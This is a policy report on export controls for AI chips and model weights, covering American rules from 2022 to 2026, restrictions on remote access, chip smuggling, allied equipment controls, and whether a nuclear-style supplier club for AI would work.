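Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, so companies spread the work over thousands of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips from the American company Nvidia. The largest American clusters have many times more chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the American rule of January 2025 as based on this need for large clusters. Even with good engineers, a buyer without enough chips cannot train a large model in a reasonable time.

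Chips are also physical goods that few companies can make. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, and its American rival AMD both depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for its most advanced printing machines, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips. An advanced chip factory would take far more people to build than Kemp's basic centrifuge plant, for which a few dozen may be enough.

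The United States can also restrict sales by foreign factories. Its foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad if the factory used certain American technology or equipment, as almost every advanced factory does. American law still applies after a chip is built into a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Washington therefore doesn't need to ask Taiwan's government before forbidding a Taiwanese company to supply a Chinese one. Supplier clubs don't give their members this power over one another.

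### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula doubles MacTOPS to count both steps. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Nvidia's H100 can do 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It does half as many a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

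TPP is a peak figure, like the one-gigaflop rating of India's PARAM, and a real cluster achieves less. TPP also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running large models.

A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could buy many small chips, each under the TPP limit, and connect them. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 8, which is high enough to require an American licence, although its TPP is less than half the general limit of 4,800.

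### The American rules from 2022 to 2025

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links but about the same peak computing power for AI. Both fell just outside the controls, as China had claimed its M-11 missile fell just outside missile controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

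In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H800 needed a licence under this rule. Companies also had to notify the Bureau before selling certain weaker chips in a "gray zone", according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). To stop chips reaching China through other countries, the Bureau extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China.

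In December 2024 the Bureau added the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips to its controls and applied its rules to more foreign-made equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports. It was already restricting the chips and the machines that make them.

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners in the first tier could keep buying chips with few limits, while embargoed countries in the third, including China, remained cut off. All other countries, including India and several EU members such as Poland, were in the middle tier, where a national ceiling limited the chips that most buyers could import. The rule also introduced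 the first American control on model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model.

Critics had long complained that suppliers in the clubs sort countries by who they are, and the middle tier invited the same complaint. A buyer in that tier could still order up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Chip companies and partner governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the requirements. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the older controls on China stayed in force. The Bureau also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, risked breaking American law because their production may have violated the export rules.

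### Licensed sales of the H200

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy towards China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits: a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919, qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, does not. A seller must also check its customers and limit its sales volume in China to half its volume in the United States.

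The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. It had made the same change for slow drones in 2021, but those drones were meant for friendly buyers, whereas the H200 policy let an adversary apply for a capable chip one generation behind the best. One reason to allow this is that a country that buys American chips has less incentive to develop its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, although his company would also profit.

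### Renting computing power

A Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent time on them in a data centre abroad. In the mid-2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Much of this computing power served customers in China. This seemed to be legal, because the Bureau had advised that a company selling computing power as a service was not exporting anything to the user.

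A Bureau rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" has restricted this trade since 19 November 2026. The Bureau is accepting public comments on it until January. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from the embargoed countries or Macau access to an "aggregate TPP" of more than 12 million. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies can use there.

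For the H200, the calculation is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or 757.96. A data centre can therefore provide these customers with 757 H200s without a licence, and the 758th takes it over the limit. The numbers for newer chips are smaller:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
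| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells its B300 chips in racks of 72, so the fourth rack would exceed the limit.

This is a low threshold for a company that wants to train a model. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100, so its cluster had a total TPP of about 32 million. DeepSeek reported that training took roughly two months. On 757 equally efficient chips, it would have taken about five months. A Chinese company with a data centre's whole allowance to itself could still train a 2024 model within the limit, but matching the training runs of the much larger clusters of 2026 would take far too long.

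The Bureau counts capacity across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster among several buildings. The limit seems to apply to each data centre or linked group rather than to each Chinese customer. If so, a company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. It could hardly train one large model on them, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data, but it could use them to run finished models for its customers.

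Since 2023, an older Bureau rule has required a licence to export chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The Bureau now says this rule always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company is the buyer or uses more than half the computing power. The table shows how the two tests would apply when one Chinese company rents H200s.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips the company rents | Rented TPP | Share of the centre | Licence test met |
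|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 25% | Neither |
| 2,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 40% | New limit of 12 million |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | Older 50% test |

Suppliers must now ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to answer, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that suppliers must also consider whether a permitted customer is training models for a Chinese company. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

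The obligations continue after delivery. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence even if it bought its chips for other customers. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one. The Bureau gave existing arrangements only this deadline, rather than an exemption like the one the NSG granted in 1992.

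### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Officials decide each case individually, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries subject to licence requirements. The United Arab Emirates has easier terms, under which most sales have a presumption of approval and certain approved companies need no licence.

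The Bureau may consider import restrictions or a worse export status for countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The Bureau also tightened the rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs, so that a Chinese designer cannot easily have a restricted chip made in Taiwan or South Korea.

The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights, but some of the new terms are stricter than the old ones. The new limit is less than half the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders, though that allowance applied to purchases and the new limit applies to what a data centre rents to particular customers.

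It is unclear whether the Bureau had the legal authority for all this. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the Bureau had supported such legislation, which suggests it doubted its existing powers. The bill has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new rule departs from the Bureau's earlier advice on cloud services. The Bureau's claim that the "for an entity" rule had always covered renting is the weakest part of its position, because data centres had reason to rely on that advice. The Bureau has nonetheless urged companies that broke the rule under its new interpretation to report themselves.

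### European and Japanese controls

The EU added advanced chips to its common list in 2025 as one of the entries that got round Russia's veto in Wassenaar. Its general limit is higher than the American one:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| TPP at which any chip needs a licence | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| Lower TPP limit for dense chips | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Destinations | About 45 countries, and companies anywhere with headquarters in an embargoed country or Macau | All countries outside the EU |

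A large chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a low density would therefore need a licence in the United States but not in the EU. This gap is small because the leading chips far exceed both limits. The two regimes differ more in their choice of destinations. The EU entry follows the supplier clubs in naming no target, and leaves each member state to judge the buyer. Few companies in Europe design or make AI chips, so the EU's controls on chipmaking machines matter more than its controls on chips.

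Japan and the Netherlands are important because their companies make machines that China cannot yet replace. The most advanced chip-printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns than older machines can because its wavelength is much shorter. Only ASML makes them, and since 2019 the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship any to China. In September 2023 the Netherlands also began to require licences for the best of ASML's older machines. Chinese factories can print fairly advanced chips with those older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

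Japan's list took effect in July 2023 and covers 23 kinds of equipment, including machines that clean, coat and etch silicon wafers. Exporters need an individual licence unless the buyer is in one of 42 friendly countries or regions. Neither government named China in its rules.

The three governments have not always agreed. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of two older ASML models that the United States had brought under its own controls in 2023. Some American senators support a bill, described in Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, that would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The Trump administration has also sought cooperation through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

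### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody outside the companies and governments concerned knows how many restricted chips have reached China, and the largest cases are still allegations. The Singapore company Megaspeed, which rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) refers to reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*, intermediaries allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, made by the American company Super Micro Computer and containing Nvidia chips.

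If true, these would be cases of private leakage from supplier states, as with the European firms in the Khan network. They would not show that the controls failed altogether, because a buyer who has to smuggle pays more and cannot easily get repairs. The $12 billion is a poor guide to the scale of smuggling, since it covers chips that Megaspeed may have kept in its data centres and rented out.

The government's reaction to Megaspeed resembles its handling of Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, when it avoided imposing the heaviest penalties. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, faced criticism for not putting the company on the US trade blacklist, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had acted late. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security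 Council had written the November rule, which was unusual for a Commerce Department rule.

Renting is easier to estimate than smuggling because the data centres operate openly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard (2026), which relayed a report by Nikkei Asia. If these estimates are right, Chinese companies would have to expand their domestic capacity by a third to replace all the computing power they rent abroad at the end of 2026, and by half at the end of 2027.

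These figures suggest that the old controls had a large gap and that the new rule could do considerable damage if the Bureau enforces it. They are forecasts, though, and presumably do not account for the rule. Licences could leave part of the trade intact.

Business Standard also reported a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The United States does not allow these chips to be sold to China. If DePue is right, the companies could have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. Either way, the success of recent Chinese models would be poor evidence that China can do without American chips.

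Early signs suggest that suppliers are taking the November rule seriously. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reported that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. This is a single report without details, and the suspensions may end once lawyers have studied the rule.

### China's own chips

China's effort to build its own AI chips began before the American controls. Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule, although the United States had put Huawei on its trade blacklist by then. As with India's heavy-water reactors, the refusal gave an existing programme customers. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips had a reason to accept an inferior product and help improve it.

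DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to Business Standard, with the project due in 2027. If it succeeds, this will be better evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's than a chip's specifications, because training a large model also tests the memory, the software and the links between chips. Other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Switching means rewriting and retesting code that engineers have refined for years.

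Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, and that they were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He was defending the administration's policy, so his estimate of the gap deserves some caution. The shortage of orders is stronger evidence, because companies desperate for computing power should have wanted an H200 more than a weaker domestic chip. But they may also have had better foreign chips, rented or smuggled, which would reduce their need for the H200. The November rule will help to distinguish these explanations. If H200 orders rise as renting becomes harder, China's own chips were a smaller reason for the low orders than they seemed.

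Renewed American sales could also hold back China's chip industry, as C-DAC's head feared Cray's return would do to India's computer makers. China is better placed than India was to protect its industry, since its government can discourage companies from buying foreign chips and its market is large enough to support several domestic suppliers. China's weakness is in manufacturing, because Huawei needs Chinese factories that can make advanced chips without ASML's best machines, whereas C-DAC could buy its processors abroad.

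### China's restrictions on critical minerals

Unlike Pakistan, India and Libya, which had little that their suppliers needed, China can respond to a refusal by withholding exports of its own. In December 2024, after the United States widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and military equipment, and China mines or refines much of the world's supply. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony.

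China added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during the trade war over American tariffs, and broadened them that October. The controls helped make Washington back down, according to the same report. The two presidents agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October, and China suspended the ban on gallium and the other minerals the following month.

The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027 (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). Exporters still need ordinary licences, and sales to the American military remain forbidden. China extended the suspension eight days after Washington announced the rule on rented computing, although it had threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China had reason to hold back, because another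 ban would encourage American companies to find other mines and refineries, much as chip controls encourage Chinese companies to turn to Huawei.

Minerals are easier to replace than advanced chips in one respect, because other countries have deposits and the refining methods are well known. But a new mine or refinery takes years to build, and until then China can interrupt supply at short notice. On 30 November it imposed export controls on some advanced robots and their components, and on 1 December its commerce ministry again condemned the American rule on remote access, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a little over a month before data centres that serve Chinese companies must have American licences.

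## Export controls on AI models

Besides chips, a government that wants to hold back a rival in AI could try to withhold the methods for building a model, the finished model, or access to a model that stays on its developer's computers.

| What a buyer might want | What the buyer would get | Controls in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Published algorithms and training techniques | Generally exempt, because they are public |
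| Model weights | The trained numbers that suffice to run a model | No dedicated control since November 2026 |
| Use over the internet | Answers from a model that someone else runs | Mostly the developer's own limits |
| Computing power | Chips, bought or rented, to train a model | Chip export controls |

The weights are the part of an AI model that most resembles the goods on a control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in January 2025 that developers write a model's structure as computer code, then train it by adjusting the weights using huge amounts of data until the output becomes useful. Rivals can often find the structure in public documents or work it out, but making new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer and can more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping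 to design weapons.

A customer who uses a model over the internet gets only its answers. Selling those answers would not be an export under the Bureau's older view that renting out computing power exports nothing to the user. The January 2025 rule put no new limits on this kind of access.

### Models under the Wassenaar definitions

SIPRI explains that an AI model can need an export licence even though no list entry mentions AI, because the model could count as software or technology.

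Governments control software if a control list describes it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as blueprints and formulae, and could include training data and weights. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance or functions that the list controls. Software and technology in the public domain are generally exempt.

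A hypothetical missile company collects and labels thermal images of tanks, then uses them to train a model that helps one particular anti-tank missile find its target. The missile is on the munitions list, and the company has published neither the model nor the images. The model is specially designed software, so the company needs a licence to export it. The labelled images are probably required technology, because the missile could not recognise tanks as well without them. The basic learning algorithm is not required technology, because it would work equally well for a model that sorts fruit.

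In a doubtful case, a second company that sells a general image-recognition model retrains it on aerial photographs to follow moving vehicles, then sells the same retrained version to city traffic departments and a foreign maker of military drones. One licensing officer could conclude that the company modified the software for a listed drone, and another that it modified the software for aerial cameras in general. SIPRI reports that states differ in how strictly they interpret the phrase. If the company had put the retrained model in the public domain, it would normally need no licence, even though the model would work just as well in the drone.

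Many arms companies prepare their own training data, which makes their models easier to classify. A large language model is much harder to classify. It might help an engineer improve a listed missile, but it also helps with thousands of unrelated tasks, so it is hard to call it "specially designed" or "required" for any of them. SIPRI warns that controlling all widely useful models would seriously disrupt trade and AI development. Catch-all controls can still apply when the exporter knows of a weapons use. But governments have not agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify special restrictions, and SIPRI suggests they state their positions more clearly.

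### The American control on weights

The only dedicated control on model weights was entry 4E091 on the US Commerce Control List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security created in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The Bureau used training computation as a rough measure of ability because a model of a given design generally improves with more of it. It did not control smaller models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar ones.

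The entry gave a formula for a simple layer in which every input connects to every output. If the layer has N weights, each item of training data takes 2N operations to pass forward through it and 4N to work backwards and correct the weights. Training on D items therefore takes

operations = 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training run. A model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion fragments. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them would need nearly four months at full speed to reach the 10^26 limit. DeepSeek trained for two months on 2,048 chips, which comes to at most about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit.

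Exporters needed a licence for every destination. The Bureau presumed it would approve licences for 18 close partners and deny them for everyone else. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country could receive weights without a licence, even in most non-partner countries, if they took specified security measures. The entry also covered models that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. The Bureau justified the strict policy by pointing out that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's abilities permanently.

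Because published weights were exempt, an American developer unlikely to get a licence to send its weights to one Indian university could have put them on the internet for everyone. The Bureau allowed this because, in January 2025, it knew of no published model above the limit and judged the best published models weaker than the best closed ones. It also valued what researchers and small companies did with open models, such as studying AI safety and building translation apps.

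Closed models that were no better than the best published one were exempt too, because there would be little reason to steal them. This could raise the limit in practice, since if matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, any closed model trained with fewer would need no licence. The Bureau planned to compare models by their combined results on common benchmarks, so a closed model that was ordinary overall but unusually good at cyberattacks could have escaped control.

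The control on model weights had no effect in practice because the Bureau never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally deleted 4E091, and Holland & Knight reports that it also removed the provision on models trained abroad.

Some indirect controls remain. Mondaq describes a May 2025 warning that the Bureau might blacklist foreign companies that train models for Chinese companies, if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the November rule, chip suppliers must also consider whether a data centre's customers provide finished models to Chinese companies. Supplying a model to a Chinese company can therefore affect a data centre's access to chips, although no entry covers the weights.

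Deleting 4E091 probably changed little for developers that keep their weights in the United States, because they already have commercial reasons to guard them. It matters more for weights stored abroad. The Bureau had expected American developers to need foreign data centres to serve their customers well, and the 2025 rule would have required security measures for the strongest models there. Developers now have more freedom to decide how well to protect those models.

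### Why weights are harder to deny than centrifuges

Pakistan needed about a decade to make weapons-grade uranium, even with the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

Copying the weights costs almost nothing. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours, so the Bureau exaggerated when it wrote that stolen weights could go anywhere in the world "instantaneously". A developer that monitors its outgoing traffic would have time to notice the transfer, but once the file is out, its new owner can make any number of copies.

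Customs officers cannot intercept an AI model sent electronically the way Italian authorities intercepted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts. SIPRI notes that governments have to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics, which look for evidence after a violation has occurred. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

Openly published models trail the leading closed models by months, which limits what denial can achieve. If a developer finishes a model in January and someone publishes an equally capable one in October, a buyer refused in January waits nine months and one refused in August waits two. By comparison, export controls may have delayed Pakistan's nuclear programme by years.

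A delay of a few months could still be useful. In 2025 the Bureau aimed to slow the spread of each generation of models so that governments and companies had time to understand the risks and prepare. For example, a software company could use the delay to fix weaknesses that a new model had found. But an open model may match a closed one on common benchmarks and still lag behind on a particular dangerous skill, or the reverse, so the average lag is a poor guide to how long any one ability stays unavailable in open models.

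A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. No weights cross a border, and the rival may need only an ordinary customer account. The Bureau tried to deal with this in 4E091. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data that another closed model had generated, the developer had to add the other model's training operations to its own model's total.

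The next table applies this rule to three hypothetical companies. Each uses 4 × 10^25 operations for its own training and draws answers from a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The totals leave out the operations needed to generate the answers, which would also count in the second and third cases.

| Share of training on the other model's answers | Other model's weights | Operations counted | Over the 10^26 limit? |
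|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Closed | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| 25% | Closed | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 25% | Published | 4 × 10^25 | No |

This was a sensible way to count, but it would have been hard to enforce, because only the company that trained the new model knows for certain where its data came from. That company could also have kept the generated data out of the count by publishing it first, since the rule counted only unpublished data. And the rule controlled exports of the new model's weights, so it did nothing to stop a company in China from using a distilled model at home.

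### Access limits set by developers

The strongest closed models are easier to deny because few companies have them. The Bureau assessed in January 2025 that developers closely guarded the weights of these models. When customers use a model over the internet, its developer can build in refusals, watch for misuse and close accounts. In 2026 developers also limited who could use the most advanced cyber features of some new models.

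A developer that offers its model over the internet can cut off a customer's access, much as a supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel. Centrifuge suppliers never had this power, because a seller cannot switch off a centrifuge once it arrives. But a customer that one developer refuses can try another, or download an open model that is nearly as good, just as India found other fuel suppliers for Tarapur.

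These private limits do not amount to a supplier club because companies, not governments, set them. Each developer writes its own terms, and its competitors have no general duty to find out which customers it has refused. Developers that agreed to refuse the same customers could also face questions under competition law.

Developers also have weaker reasons to cooperate on restrictions. Gheorghe found that buyers gain when nuclear suppliers compete, and AI companies compete for customers. If one company publishes a comparable model, buyers can get the abilities that the others restrict. A buyer refused an enrichment plant by some suppliers would pay more to get one elsewhere, but published model weights are usually free.

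Governments do not appear to have consulted one another about these limits through any supplier club. Some may have spoken privately to developers in their own countries, but that gives other states no say. The United States also wrote 4E091 on its own. If an American developer refuses to let a Brazilian bank use its cyber tools to test the bank's defences, the bank has no licensing decision to challenge. Brazil could raise a refused nuclear export with other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it has no such forum for a company's terms of service.

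## Whether a supplier club for AI would work

Several researchers have proposed governing AI with institutions modelled on the nuclear ones, and the United States has gathered partners into a group that could grow into a supplier club for AI. The argument from precedent is that technology denial bought time against some nuclear and missile programmes, so it could do the same for AI. It depends on six premises:

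1. A few countries supply something that every developer of advanced AI needs, and this will not change soon.
2. Those countries agree on whom to refuse.
3. They can define the items they control and keep the definition up to date.
4. They can see where the items end up.
5. Governments use the time that refusals gain.
6. Exclusion does not push outsiders into evading the controls or building rival products.

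If each of the six premises had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold would be about 26% (0.8^6). The 80% figure is invented, and the premises are not independent, since three suppliers can agree more easily than fifty. A club can also do some good when a premise is only partly true. The nuclear controls leaked, for example, but they probably still made Pakistan's centrifuges slower and more expensive to build.

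### Few makers, divided governments

Supply is more concentrated for AI than it was in any of the older cases. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The main companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, India found three other suppliers, but a chipmaker that cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines has no other supplier.

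Making a chip also requires every step in the process. If there were ten steps, each with three possible suppliers, a club could stop production by getting the three suppliers at any one step to refuse, but a country that wanted to be independent would have to replace the suppliers at all ten steps.

The comparison makes chips look a little more concentrated than they are. The NSG figures count every maker whose product meets the threshold, including mediocre ones. By that standard, China's Huawei would probably count as a maker of AI chips that need an American licence, since its chips are good enough for DeepSeek to plan its next model around them.

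Belfield expects the concentration to last because companies took decades and spent trillions of dollars to build the chain. He assumes that each generation of models will need far more computing power than the last, and concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if this stopped being true or if developers learned to train models across scattered sites. On the trend he used, the largest training run of 2030 could take 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and need tens of millions of chips like the H100. That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which few states or companies could afford even if they could buy freely, so a club would matter mainly for China and a few other rich buyers.

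It is more doubtful whether the suppliers agree on whom to refuse. CoCom's members had a declared adversary in common. The NSG, which had none, took until 1992 to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. The Dutch and American governments both keep ASML's best machines out of China but disagree about the older ones.

American senators introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to settle that disagreement in Washington's favour. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The bill could also stop ASML from servicing the more than 300 machines it already has in China. ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue there in 2025, and its finance chief said a full servicing ban could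 cut total revenue by 14–15%.

Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December. Two days earlier Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, had said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Both remarks appear in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, published by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in Western quarrels. However, the newspaper was relaying Reuters, and IO+ describes the same Dutch position. Šefčovič added that the EU shared the aim of preventing misuse, so the dispute is partly about who decides on the controls. Critics find it inconsistent that the United States would stop Dutch sales of older machines while it lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China.

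### Defining and tracking the chips

The older clubs have kept their lists fairly current through small yearly changes, but the MTCR's members could not agree to change a drone threshold that affected a large market. A club could define AI chips well enough, because officials can calculate total processing performance (TPP) from a chip's specifications. The definition would also cover little else. By Belfield's figures, the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. The NSG's list, by contrast, includes turboexpanders, which ordinary gas plants use.

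Keeping the definition of controlled chips current would be harder. Nvidia's B300 has 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of its H100. The US Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its chip limits in 2023 and its licensing policy in 2026 without needing other governments' consent. In a club that decided by consensus, a member with a chip company to protect could have blocked either change. No measure comparable to TPP is in use for model weights. The one American attempt, based on the computation used in training, never took effect.

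Khan's network showed how a shipment through a third country can hide its destination. Chip sales also pass through third countries, sometimes for innocent reasons, which makes them hard to trace. Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. Some may have gone to China. Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, cites reports alleging that at least $7.5 billion worth reached China through companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive.

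American officials had opportunities to find out. The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and in June 2025 its inspectors checked goods and documents at the company with Singapore's help. Washington was still arguing about the company in November 2026. Singapore's home affairs ministry complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's investigations. Brockmann found that members of the existing clubs are also reluctant to share intelligence, so a new club would not necessarily solve the problem.

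Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, but governments could track them in other ways. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique number in a register, randomly auditing who holds it, and later building in features that reveal its location. The Chip Security Act, one of several bills before the US Congress, would require checks on the destination before officials approve an export. Large data centres are easier to find than single shipments because of their size and electricity use, so a club could probably detect a huge training cluster in a third country before it could account for every server.

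### The use of the time, and the reaction

The governments of South Korea and Argentina changed their minds while their weapons programmes were delayed. Delaying Pakistan's programme achieved less because the United States gave priority to the war in Afghanistan.

Belfield argues that denial works quickly with chips because each generation is out of date within a few years or even months, so buyers can't usefully stockpile them. This is less true of the machines that make chips. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's older machines for three years of expansion. A new sales ban would not affect them much until that stock runs out. A ban on servicing would hurt them sooner, because without ASML's maintenance, factories would produce a smaller share of usable chips within 12 to 18 months.

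It is less clear what governments would do with the time. The Straits Times reported that, after the presidents of the United States and China met in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view the lead is an end in itself, so denial has no natural stopping point. Governments could also use the time to repair weak software or negotiate with China. They have begun to negotiate but have not linked the talks to the controls.

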